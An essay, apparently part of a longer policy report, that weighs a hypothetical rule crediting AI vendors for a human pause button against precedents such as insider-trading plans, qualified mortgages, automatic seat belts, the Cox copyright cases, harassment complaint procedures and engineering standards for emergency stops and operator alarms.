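Executives can still profit by cancelling a plan. Kim and colleagues found 311 cancellations between June 2023 and June 2025, and on average the shares rose afterwards. Companies disclosed the cancellations an average of 82 days later, in their next quarterly or annual report. There were few, perhaps because executives know cancellations will become public. Nobody has comparable records from before the reform, so it is impossible to tell whether disclosure reduced the number.

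The SEC's amendments require executives to report gifts of shares within two business days. The old rules allowed them to wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. Because an executive who gives shares to charity can deduct what they were worth on the day of the gift, the delay left time to pretend that the gift had happened on an earlier day when the price was higher. Prices tended to peak on the reported date of large gifts. After the amendments, the average reporting delay fell from 55 days to five, and the suspicious peak disappeared for gifts above $1 million. There was no such improvement across gifts of all sizes, but executives have less to gain from misdating a small one.

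Disclosure can also change harmless behavior. Companies now have to list stock options that they grant to executives close to important announcements. Kim and colleagues found no sign that earlier grants had exploited good news, yet the share of grants made near financial reports and earnings announcements fell from 13.1 to 9.3 percent. Companies apparently moved grants to avoid looking suspicious.

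The reform may have harmed other investors, since insiders' sales reveal information about a company. Kim and colleagues found that share prices became slightly less efficient at the companies most affected. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025) reports on another study, which found that efficiency need not fall, because outside investors did more of their own research. Searches for the affected companies' filings rose significantly after the amendments.

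### Mortgages and the 43 percent line

The mortgage rule took effect in January 2014. It originally limited qualified mortgages to borrowers whose monthly debt payments were no more than 43 percent of their monthly income. A lender could still make a loan above that limit, but without the presumption of compliance.

In *Regulating Household Leverage*, DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020) used "jumbo" loans, which are too large for the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, to measure how lenders responded. The 43 percent limit affected smaller loans that those companies could buy differently, because those loans had another way to qualify. DeFusco and colleagues compared jumbo loans above and below the limit, and used the smaller loans to separate the rule's effect from other changes in the market.

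Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, or roughly $800 to $1,200 a year at first on a loan of $800,000. The effect on lending was much larger. Of every 100 loans that lenders would otherwise have made above the limit, the rule eliminated about 15 and made about 17 smaller relative to the borrower's income. The other 68 went ahead at a slightly higher interest rate.

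Some lenders evidently preferred losing business to lending without the presumption. Morse's warning about people outside a safe harbor applies here because the law did not forbid any of the 15 missing loans.

The rule reduced lending above the debt-to-income limit without doing much to reduce defaults. Rice Business, the business school where Johnson teaches, reports that the study found only a weak link between the debt-to-income ratio and default. The Center for Responsible Lending (2019), an advocacy group, likewise argued that the ratio alone barely predicts risk among borrowers with good or fairly good credit.

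The ratio can mislead because it ignores how much money a borrower has left after debt payments. A borrower who earns $20,000 a month and owes 45 percent of it fails the test with $11,000 left before tax, while one who earns $4,000 and owes 42 percent passes with $2,320 left. The ratio also ignores savings, which can carry a family through several months without work.

### From a debt ratio to a price

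The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the mortgage rule, requires the CFPB to assess each of its significant rules. The bureau published its findings on the mortgage rule in its *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019), and then announced that it would reconsider the debt ratio. Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, in *Ability to repay a mortgage*, saw a mismatch between the ratio and the law's goals.

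In December 2020 the CFPB replaced the 43 percent limit with a test based on price, which became mandatory in October 2022. Under the new test, a typical loan qualifies if its annual percentage rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above the average for low-risk borrowers. The lender must still consider the borrower's income and debts, but the loan no longer has to meet a fixed ratio of debt to income.

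Testing a loan by its price has two advantages. The price reflects everything the lender knows about the borrower's risk, including savings and credit history. And if a loan is slightly too expensive to qualify, the lender can charge less, which helps the borrower. Under the old test, the lender had to shrink the loan or turn the borrower away.

But price has weaknesses too. If lenders all underestimate risk at the same time, as many did before the 2008 financial crisis, their bad loans will look safe. Lenders can also charge some groups more than others for the same risk. The Center for Responsible Lending (2020) supported a price test but asked the CFPB to deny the safe harbor to lenders that discriminate in this way.

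### Whether the stronger protection changed lending

The 2020 revision kept price as the test for whether a qualified mortgage got the conclusive safe harbor or only the rebuttable presumption. The Congressional Research Service puts the usual dividing line for home purchases at 1.5 percentage points above the average prime rate. The Federal Reserve (2015) noted that lenders might feel more secure with the conclusive safe harbor.

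If they did, lenders might cut the price of loans just above the line, or make fewer of them. DeFusco and colleagues could not determine whether this happened, because they compared loans that qualified with loans that did not. Their estimates measure the value of having any presumption, not the extra value of a conclusive one.

The difference in lending may be small. Calhoun (2014), who led the Center for Responsible Lending, told a House committee that the vast majority of loans would get the conclusive safe harbor. Borrowers with more expensive loans can rebut the presumption only on narrow grounds, so lenders may not fear losing many cases. Any difference would also be hard to interpret, because borrowers who pay higher rates are usually riskier, and lenders might avoid them regardless of the law.

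### What carries over to a stop button

Executives changed their behavior as soon as the SEC changed the requirements for the defense. Companies that sell AI systems would probably respond to the sample rule by installing whatever kind of override it described. But a change in behavior is not enough, because lenders also changed their practices in response to the mortgage rule and defaults hardly fell. Lawmakers need evidence that AI systems with a pause button cause less harm before they presume that such systems comply.

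That evidence is much harder to get for overrides than for trades or loans. When an executive sells shares, the date and price are recorded and anyone can look up the later price, so researchers can calculate what the executive would have lost by waiting. Lenders record a borrower's debts and later learn whether the borrower repaid. With thousands of cases, researchers can detect a difference of even 2 or 3 percent.

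An override that nobody uses leaves no such record. If the benefits office's caseworkers don't press pause on Monday night, the log looks the same whether every cut-off was correct or nobody noticed that 75 were wrong. Appeals would reveal only the mistakes that families had the time and knowledge to contest. Serious failures may also be too rare for a single office to judge its caseworkers by them.

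A regulator could require systems to record every alert, what the caseworkers saw, and how long they took to respond, preferably from the start. For years, the SEC received useful information about trading plans on paper and then threw the paper away, so it could not easily check whether its rule worked. Good logs would show slow responses and ignored alerts, but not a problem that triggered no alert and that nobody noticed.

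The SEC's waiting period may be a better model for decisions that are not urgent. The SEC can check that an executive waited 90 days much more easily than it can check what the executive knew. A regulator could require the ten-day hold on benefit cut-offs that the rival firm's software offered. An inspector could then confirm the delay from payment records without judging how attentive the caseworkers were. The office would still need someone to read families' objections before the ten days ran out.

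## Seat belts, copyright and harassment rules: features and procedures that went unused

The sample rule would reward a company for having a pause button, whether or not anyone used it. American law has offered similar credit for automatic seat belts, policies against online piracy and workplace complaints procedures. Companies often chose belts that drivers could detach, piracy policies that managers could ignore and complaints procedures that employees were afraid to use. In each field, regulators or courts eventually had to ask whether people used the feature or procedure.

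### Automatic belts that drivers could detach

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seat belts in all new cars. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without any effort. These include airbags and also automatic belts, each of which is attached to the door and wraps around the occupant when the door closes.

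Regulators had already found it hard to make people buckle up. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), drivers commonly defeated the early belt reminders by leaving the belt fastened and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so that it could not retract. For cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, the department let carmakers choose between passive restraints and an "ignition interlock", which stopped the car from starting until the belts were connected. Most chose the interlock. The public disliked it so much that in 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers. From February 1975, a car needed only a warning light that lasted four to eight seconds.

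Justice White's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) describes what happened next. In 1977 the department ordered carmakers to install passive restraints, either airbags or automatic belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. It estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

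By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars. These were much cheaper than airbags, and owners could easily detach most of them and leave them off permanently. The first automatic belt that NHTSA approved was not detachable. The agency later allowed detachable belts at a manufacturer's request, after receiving assurances that they would be just as safe.

Standard 208 gave airbags and detachable automatic belts equal credit because both protect people in a crash. But an airbag needs no cooperation from the driver, while a detachable belt stops being automatic once someone unhooks it. The driver then has to fasten it, which people were already failing to do with ordinary belts.

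NHTSA responded in 1981 by repealing the whole requirement before it took effect. The agency said it could no longer count on belt use rising by even five percentage points, and it did not want carmakers and buyers to spend about $1 billion for so small a gain. It also worried that people would resent paying for useless equipment and turn against later safety rules.

Insurers challenged the repeal, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 1983 that it was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. The agency still believed that airbags worked, so its doubts about detachable belts were a reason to stop accepting those belts, not to abandon passive restraints.

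Five justices also found that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The agency had not properly considered belts that loosen to let people out but do not detach, although it had approved such a design for General Motors in 1978. Even detachable belts might help people who buckled up only occasionally, because an automatic belt, once reattached, would protect them on every later trip, while an ordinary belt has to be fastened each time.

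In surveys, people whose cars had automatic belts wore belts more than twice as often as people with manual belts. This evidence was encouraging but weak, because those cars also had ignition interlocks and their buyers were not typical drivers. The other four justices thought this gave NHTSA enough reason to doubt that detachable belts would do much good. The majority sent the question back to the agency without deciding it.

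In 1984 the Department of Transportation issued a new rule, phased in from the 1987 model year. Carmakers could still comply with automatic belts, detachable or not, as a later Justice Department brief confirms. But during the phase-in, the rule gave extra credit for better technology by counting a car with something other than automatic belts, such as an airbag, as one and a half cars. A company required to put passive restraints in 30,000 cars could therefore meet its quota with 20,000 airbag cars. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws making people wear seat belts.

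Congress eventually took away the choice by requiring airbags in all new passenger cars and light trucks by 1998, according to Kratzke (1995) in *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208*. According to a history on the website of IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute, the market had already overtaken the older requirement.

People still needed seat belts in cars with airbags. In the airbag law, Congress called the airbag a supplement to lap and shoulder belts and urged every state to require people to wear them. Belt use was 86 percent in 2012, according to NHTSA. The agency has since returned to reminders, and its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* requires a belt warning for rear seats.

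NHTSA found the problem with detachable belts before the rule took effect because it knew what carmakers planned to build. A regulator considering the sample rule could likewise ask software firms what override they would build to qualify. If nearly all of them described only a pause button, lawmakers could change the rule before it protected any firm.

### How Cox avoided disconnecting customers

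The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects internet companies from most copyright claims over what their customers do online. To qualify, a company must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. A policy, unlike a car part, works only if staff carry it out.

Cox, an internet provider with about 4.5 million subscribers, had a thirteen-step policy for handling notices from copyright owners who detected a subscriber sharing music or films illegally. Its response depended on how many notices it had counted against that subscriber. *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), a decision by the federal Fourth Circuit appeals court, describes the steps.

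| Notice | What Cox did |
|---|---|
| 1st | Nothing |
| 2nd to 7th | Emailed a warning |
| 8th and 9th | Blocked everything except a warning page until the subscriber clicked to acknowledge it |
| 10th and 11th | Suspended service until the subscriber spoke to a technician |
| 12th | Suspended service until the subscriber spoke to a specialized technician |
| 13th | Suspended service again and, for the first time, considered termination |

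Few subscribers were likely to reach the last step. Cox counted no more than one notice per subscriber per day, limited how many it would accept from each copyright owner or agent, and reset the count every six months. It also deleted every notice from Rightscorp, an agent of the music publisher BMG, without reading it. Cox objected to those notices because they invited subscribers to settle for $20 or $30, but it never considered removing the offer and forwarding the rest.

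Terminated subscribers could soon return. In 2009 the manager in charge told staff that they could reactivate these customers and restart the count, and called this "an unwritten semi-policy". The manager told one employee that a termination fulfilled the company's duty under the safe harbor, after which Cox could start over and "collect a few extra weeks of payments". Until September 2012, Cox reactivated every subscriber it had terminated for infringement.

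Cox then told staff that terminations would be real, but the average fell from 15.5 a month to less than one. Between September 2012 and October 2014 Cox terminated 21 subscribers, at least 17 of whom had paid late or used too much bandwidth. At most four were terminated for copyright infringement, compared with more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions. Cox was much stricter about excessive bandwidth, for which it had a three-strike policy.

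BMG sued in 2014. Cox argued that a "repeat infringer" was someone whom a court had repeatedly found liable, and that it had kept no such person as a subscriber. The Fourth Circuit rejected this reading because Congress had wanted people who repeatedly infringed copyright to face a realistic threat of losing their internet access, and copyright owners rarely sue the same subscriber twice.

Cox's better argument rested on the words "appropriate circumstances". A notice is only an accusation, and cutting off a household's internet is a severe penalty that may also punish people who did nothing wrong. The judges accepted that providers need some flexibility, but Cox could not identify any criteria its staff had used to decide which circumstances were appropriate. In one case a manager spared a customer who had already received a final warning, noting that the customer paid more than $400 a month.

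The court concluded in February 2018 that Cox had "essentially" no policy and could not use the safe harbor. It still threw out a $25 million jury award to BMG and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that Cox could be liable if it should have known about the infringement.

The decision depended on the DMCA's requirement that a company implement its policy. If the law had required only a written policy, Cox's thirteen steps might have been enough, much as early trading plans protected executives who could cancel them at will. The burden of proof also mattered, because Cox had to show that it had carried out its policy and could not produce a single case in which it had followed through on a final warning. If having a policy had created a presumption of compliance, BMG would have had to prove that Cox had not carried it out.

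### When a safe harbor loses its value

Sony and other music companies sued Cox over similar conduct and won a $1 billion jury verdict. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision upholding Cox's liability on March 25, 2026. The Court narrowed the liability from which the safe harbor protects providers, which made the policy much less important, but it did not find that Cox had run the policy properly.

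The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that, under the new test, a provider is responsible for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Showing that the provider kept serving a customer it knew was infringing is not enough. Cox was not liable because it sold ordinary internet access, which has many lawful uses.

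The music companies objected that the safe harbor would be pointless if providers did not have to terminate repeat infringers. The majority answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability" (quoted in *Observations on Cox v. Sony*), so its conditions, like those of other safe harbors, are optional.

Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She argued that internet providers now face little risk of liability, so they have little reason to keep following the conditions of the DMCA's safe harbor. Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* quotes her warning that the decision would "eviscerate" the safe harbor.

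A provider has less reason to qualify for a safe harbor when the risk outside it is low. Suppose, using invented figures, that a genuine termination policy costs a provider $2 million a year, mostly in lost subscriptions, and that a defeat in court would cost $100 million. If the yearly chance of defeat without the safe harbor is 5 percent, the policy saves an average of $5 million a year, more than it costs. If a court decision lowers that chance to 1 percent, the policy saves only $1 million, and the provider would do better to drop it.

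Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, however, predicts that most companies will keep following the conditions for extra protection. That seems more likely for websites that store users' videos or music than for internet providers like Cox. Copyright owners can still sue a business that profits directly from infringement and has the power to stop it. An appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox, because its subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online.

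The sample rule would have the same limitation. If people harmed by AI systems rarely won in court anyway, a presumption of compliance would give software firms little reason to add even a pause button. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could make the DMCA's conditions mandatory in some cases. Providers would then have to act against repeat infringers even if they didn't need protection from a lawsuit.

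### Complaints procedures that employees feared

The Supreme Court's June 1998 decisions in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* gave employers a partial defense against harassment claims. An employer is generally responsible when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee. But if the harassment did not lead to a firing, demotion or similar action, the employer can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use a complaints procedure or other help the employer offered.

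Dobbin and Kalev (2020) recall in the Harvard Business Review that training and complaints procedures had seemed like good news for both employees and companies. By the time of the rulings, 95 percent of companies had complaints procedures and 74 percent had training.

The defense is stricter than the sample rule because the employer must show reasonable care. But it can also reward an employer for a procedure that nobody uses. If employees expect retaliation, they will stay silent, and the employer can cite their silence in court, so the judge has to find out why they did not complain.

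In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case decided in 2000, an employee accused her supervisor of harassment. Under the company's policy, employees were to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in her case was the accused harasser. The policy included no promise of protection from retaliation, and she testified that she and several coworkers were afraid to complain. It also conflicted with guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The judge acknowledged these flaws but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the company.

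Judges had been accepting such procedures for years. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 in *When organizations rule*. They found that judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had complaints procedures, formal evaluations or similar arrangements. The researchers call this deference, which includes cases where a judge never asks whether a procedure works, or relies on it despite strong evidence that it doesn't.

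In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to study who won. Deference appeared in more than 35 percent of trial court opinions by 1999. In appeals courts it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. In a 1984 case, an appeals court held a dismissed worker's failure to use the company's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless".

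Employers did much better when judges deferred to their procedures. In the study's statistical model, each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny lowered the odds that the worker would win anything by about two-thirds. One such procedure would cut a worker's chance from 43 percent, the sample average, to about 20 percent. The drop was almost as large as when a judge examined a procedure and found it adequate.

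Deference may not have caused all these victories. A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned its procedures only to support the result. But the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor workers. It also appeared when employers asked to win without a trial, where judges must not draw inferences against the worker. The opinions end in 1999, so most predate the new harassment defense and show little about how well it has worked.

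Some judges did check how employers used their rules. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its policy against employing relatives. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway.

### Where procedures and training helped

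Harassment is hard to measure, partly because training can teach people to recognize and report more of it. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) therefore used women's share of management as an indirect measure. Harassment often drives women out of their jobs, so a program that reduces it should leave more women in management. They followed 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002 and compared that share before and after each employer introduced a program.

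On average, no group of women increased its share of management jobs after employers introduced complaints procedures, and Asian-American women's share fell. The results were worse in workplaces where women held less than about 7 percent of management jobs. There, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell.

Retaliation is a plausible reason for not complaining. The study cites a survey of federal workers in which 66 percent of those who had complained said they faced retaliation. Formal complaints also rarely led employers to transfer or remove the harasser. An employee who understood this might reasonably decide not to complain, even though the employer could later use that decision in its defense.

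Complaints procedures had better results in workplaces where women held more than 37.5 percent of management jobs. Hispanic women's share of management rose there after an employer introduced a procedure, and the losses for Black and Asian-American women disappeared. The researchers suggest that women managers are more likely to believe complaints. White women did not benefit there and may have lost ground, perhaps because men felt threatened by their growing numbers.

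Harassment training for managers had the best results. It taught them to notice harassment and step in, and treated them as allies of the victims. White women's share of management rose by an estimated 16 percent in workplaces with the fewest women managers. Where women managers were most common, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women each rose by 14 to 16 percent. These are relative changes, so a 16 percent increase would take a group from 5 percent of managers to 5.8 percent. Training for ordinary employees usually listed forbidden behavior and treated them as possible harassers. White women's share of management fell after this training.

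These estimates have limits. Women leave management for many reasons besides harassment, and employers chose when to introduce each program. The researchers adjusted for many other policies and for lasting differences between workplaces, but an employer might have added a complaints procedure just as its problems were getting worse. The data also predate most online training.

Manager training did not make complaints procedures work better, so an employer with a bad procedure probably has to change the procedure itself. An EEOC task force recommended alternatives such as an independent ombudsperson, who can listen in confidence and explain a victim's options. Some online systems let a victim write a report but submit it only if someone else accuses the same person. Both address the fear of being the only one to complain.

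Leaders can make a difference too. In a study of the US armed forces that Dobbin and Kalev cite, some women said their unit's leaders made an honest and reasonable effort to stop harassment. These women found complaint handling and training more effective, and reported less harassment, although nearly all the leaders were men. This may partly be because women who have experienced less harassment think better of their leaders.

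## How engineering standards limit the credit given to emergency stops

Engineers relied on emergency stops and human operators long before AI companies did. Their standards accept that a stop button or an alert operator makes a system safer, but they limit the credit given to either one. On machinery, an emergency stop counts only as a backup to other safeguards. In a chemical plant, an operator's response to an alarm usually counts as a tenfold reduction in risk. Carmakers may build a part to a lower safety level if nearly all drivers could cope with its failure.

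### Why a machine with a stop button still needs guards

A metal press can close in half a second. A worker whose hand is under it has no time to reach the emergency stop, so the manufacturer has to fit a guard that keeps hands out. If workers need to open the guard often, it must have a switch that prevents the press from starting until they close it. The emergency stop is for problems these measures don't prevent, such as a sleeve catching in a moving part.

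The European Union's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop. These devices must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The international standards body ISO (1996) had already included this principle in an early edition of ISO 13850, its standard on emergency stops, and ISO (2015) still treats the stop as complementary to other protection.

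The regulation also requires that people be able to see the stop and reach it quickly, and that it halt the hazard as fast as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Where several machines work together, the stop must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Under the European Commission's guidance on the older machinery directive, the device includes the parts that stop the hazard as well as the red button.

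A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The manufacturer must then make the machine safe in other ways. The sample rule, by contrast, would give credit for a useless stop and none to a machine that was safe without one.

The regulation also limits how much a manufacturer can rely on human attention. Designers must avoid monitoring tasks that require long concentration and limit the need for operators to step in. Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazards. Machines whose behavior changes as they learn must stay within their defined task and space, and people must always be able to correct them. A manufacturer could not meet all these requirements with a stop button alone.

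Manufacturers that follow ISO 13850 get a presumption of conformity under the current directive. As under the AI Act, the presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses, so a press with a compliant emergency stop but no guard would still be illegal.

### How much an operator counts in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers often use a method called layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often an event that could start an accident will happen, then multiply this by the chance that each safeguard fails. This gives an estimate of how often the accident will happen, which they compare with the highest frequency the company considers tolerable.

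Suppose the cooling system of a reactor fails once every ten years, and the reactor explodes unless something prevents it. An operator who hears the alarm fails to respond correctly one time in ten. An automatic shutdown system and a pressure relief valve each fail one time in 100. The expected number of explosions per year is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one explosion in a million years. If the engineers had assumed that the operator would always respond, they would have calculated a rate of zero, and the plant would have seemed to need no shutdown system or relief valve. The sample rule makes a similar assumption about the person who can pause the AI system.

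The usual assumption is that an operator will fail one time in ten, which HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes as typical of a well-designed system. HSE accepts a lower failure rate only if designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and someone monitors and reviews the arrangements. This is far more cautious than Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly correct a fault in the 737 MAX.

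Even the tenfold reduction has conditions. According to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article for control engineers, an operator counts only if:

- the operator is not the person whose action started the problem;
- there is enough time to correct it;
- the alarm is clear, and the operator has written steps and training;
- evidence shows that operators can reliably notice the problem and act in time.

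In the article's example, an alarm sounds when a reactor reaches 180°C, and the operator has two minutes to close a valve by hand. The plant can count this response only if tests and training show that operators consistently close the valve in time. *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010), a consultancy paper, adds that plants usually have to repeat such checks at least once a year, in real operation or in drills. They also have to manage fatigue and keep records that justify the error rates they assume.

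The alarm must also be independent of the fault. If a tank overflows because its level gauge is stuck, an alarm that uses the same gauge will not sound, so the operator's response earns no credit. The benefits office has a similar problem if its only warning comes from a system that relies on the faulty payroll file. A plant also could not claim a hundredfold reduction by sending two alarms to the same operator, because a distracted or overloaded operator may miss both.

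The override in the earlier calculation would get little or no credit under this method. It would only halve the frequency of harm, and a protective layer normally has to reduce it at least tenfold to count.

Companies can still use layer-of-protection analysis badly. In December 2005 a fuel tank overflowed at Buncefield, north of London, and the vapor exploded, injuring 43 people. Official reports in 2007 included examples of how to apply the method to such tanks. Those examples led several operators and consultants to produce studies that the regulator considered inadequate. If nobody checks the numbers, a required calculation can become another document to show an inspector.

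### Why the credit for a shutdown device depends on testing

An automatic shutdown device can earn more credit than an operator, but only if someone tests it. A valve that closes only in an emergency may be stuck for months before anyone notices. Suppose such hidden faults occur *λ* times a year on average, and staff test the valve every *T* years and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the chance that the valve is stuck is close to zero. Just before the next test, it has risen to about *λ* × *T*. The average is halfway between:

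average probability of failure on demand ≈ *λ* × *T* ÷ 2

If a valve develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, the average probability that it fails when needed is 0.01 with yearly testing and 0.05 with testing every five years. The same valve therefore reduces risk by a factor of 100 in a plant that tests it yearly, but only 20 in one that tests it every five years.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose instead that a yearly test finds 90 percent of them and the rest stay hidden until the plant overhauls the valve every ten years. The average probability of failure is then:

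(0.9 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2) = 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019

The test misses only a tenth of the faults, but those faults account for more than half of the remaining risk. Pressing the benefits office's pause button on a quiet afternoon could likewise miss faults, such as one that makes the button fail only when the system is busy.

### The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer

In April 2010, a last-resort shutdown device failed on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling an oil well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The device was a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well at the seabed. Some valves were designed to close around the drill pipe. If those could not control the well, two steel blades were supposed to cut the pipe and seal the well.

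Regulators and the industry already had evidence that blowout preventers might fail to cut the pipe. In 2002 the consultancy West Engineering Services reported to the US offshore regulator on tests of preventers from seven new rigs. Five cut the pipe in workshop tests, but when the engineers allowed for conditions at the well, only three of six could. The consultancy called the results a "grim snapshot" of the industry's readiness.

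Preventers had also failed in real emergencies. A 2009 study for Transocean, the rig's owner, found eleven cases in which crews on deepwater rigs lost control of a well and activated the preventer. It brought the well under control in only six. Eleven cases are too few to give a precise failure rate, but five failures in eleven would be very unlikely if preventers failed only one time in 100.

On April 20 the Deepwater Horizon's crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. By the time they closed some of the preventer's valves, oil and gas were already above it and rising toward the rig. After the first explosion, a supervisor pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blades and released the rig from the well. The control panel responded normally, but the preventer did not, probably because the explosion had damaged the cables.

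The preventer also had an automatic system that was supposed to close the blades if it lost contact with the rig. Its two control units were meant to back each other up, but the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found in 2014 that both had wiring faults. One had drained its battery, and the other probably worked only because a second fault canceled out the first.

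Investigators agree that the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades' reach, so the blades could not cut it cleanly and seal the well, but they disagree about whether the blades closed that night or two days later. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The crew had tested the preventer regularly, but routine tests did not involve cutting pipe. Federal rules did not require crews to test the automatic system once the preventer was on the seabed. The tests could therefore miss problems like the wiring faults and the buckled pipe. Under a version of the sample rule for oil wells, the companies could have claimed the presumption because authorized workers had a button to press.

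The offshore safety regulator, BSEE, later issued three sets of rules on controlling wells.

| Year | Main changes for blowout preventers |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Preventers must be able to cut the pipe and cables in use and, after a transition period, position the pipe between the blades. Verifiers approved by BSEE check the equipment, and companies inspect every component together at least every five years. |
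| 2019 | Outside verifiers no longer need BSEE's approval. Companies may spread the inspection over five years, and may ask to test every 21 days instead of every 14. |
| 2023 | Preventers must be able to seal the well at all times, up to the limits of its design. Companies must report failures directly to BSEE and start investigating them within 90 days instead of 120. |

The 2016 rule dealt directly with the off-center pipe. The 2019 changes reduced the cost of compliance but also removed some of the checking. By the formula above, testing every 21 days instead of every 14 increases the average chance of an undetected fault by half, for faults that the test can find. But frequent tests can wear out the equipment, so the shortest interval isn't always the safest. The 2023 reporting rule may also help regulators check whether the assumed failure rates are right, since they need records of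 real failures to do that.

### How car engineers count on drivers

ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in car electronics, gives credit for drivers' ability to avoid harm. Engineers score each hazard for how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how likely the driver or someone else involved is to avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. Together, these scores determine the required safety level, from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest (ISO, 2018). Hazards that score below A need only ordinary quality control.

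The table gives the required levels for hazards that could kill someone.

| Drivers who could avoid the harm | Class | Level if the situation is common | Level if the situation is uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 99 percent | C1 | B | Ordinary quality control |
| 90 to 99 percent | C2 | C | A |
| Fewer than 90 percent | C3 | D | B |

"Common" here means more than 10 percent of driving time, and "uncommon" means less than 1 percent. Even if 99.5 percent of drivers could avoid a deadly hazard in a common situation, the carmaker would still have to meet level B. When the situation is uncommon, good controllability can remove the special requirements for that hazard, but the car's other hazards keep their own levels.

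To guard against generous estimates, the standard requires engineers to choose the less favorable class when they have reasonable doubts, to write down what they assume drivers will do, and to validate those assumptions in the finished vehicle. It still assumes a rested, licensed driver who obeys the law, although engineers must also consider foreseeable misuse. The standard's example of a highly automated system that leaves the driver out of the loop puts the hazard in C3, which gives no credit for the driver's ability to intervene.

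A study for NHTSA of systems that keep a car in its lane found that the required safety level could depend on this assumption about the driver. The researchers rated five hazards for cars at different levels of automation. In a level 2 car, which the driver must supervise, four of the hazards required safety level B if the driver stayed engaged and level D if not. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, required level D even with an attentive driver.

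The researchers considered both kinds of driver because they did not think carmakers could count on the first. One study they cited found that a distracted driver may begin to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning. Others suggested that a driver's attention could take around ten seconds to return to the road.

### What twenty successful tests prove

A carmaker can test controllability by putting people in a simulator or on a track, triggering a fault and counting how many avoid a crash. Even if everyone succeeds, the true success rate could be below 100 percent, because a small group may not include anyone who would fail.

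Suppose the true success rate is *p*. The chance that all *n* people succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. If that chance is below 5 percent, the result would be surprising, so engineers can rule out that value of *p* with 95 percent confidence. The lowest rate they can't rule out is:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| People tested, all successful | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
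| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The standard accepts 20 successes out of 20 as enough evidence for class C2, although C2 requires that at least 90 percent of drivers can cope and the test supports a figure of only about 86 percent. A design that barely deserved C2 would still usually fail the test, because if exactly 90 percent of drivers could cope, all 20 in a group would succeed only about 12 percent of the time.

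C1 makes the strongest claim about drivers and earns the most credit of the three classes, but the standard lets experts use their judgment because testing hundreds of people may not be feasible. The evidence for C1 is therefore the weakest of the three. A regulator that gave AI overrides similar credit would face the same problem, since few offices have 299 caseworkers to test.

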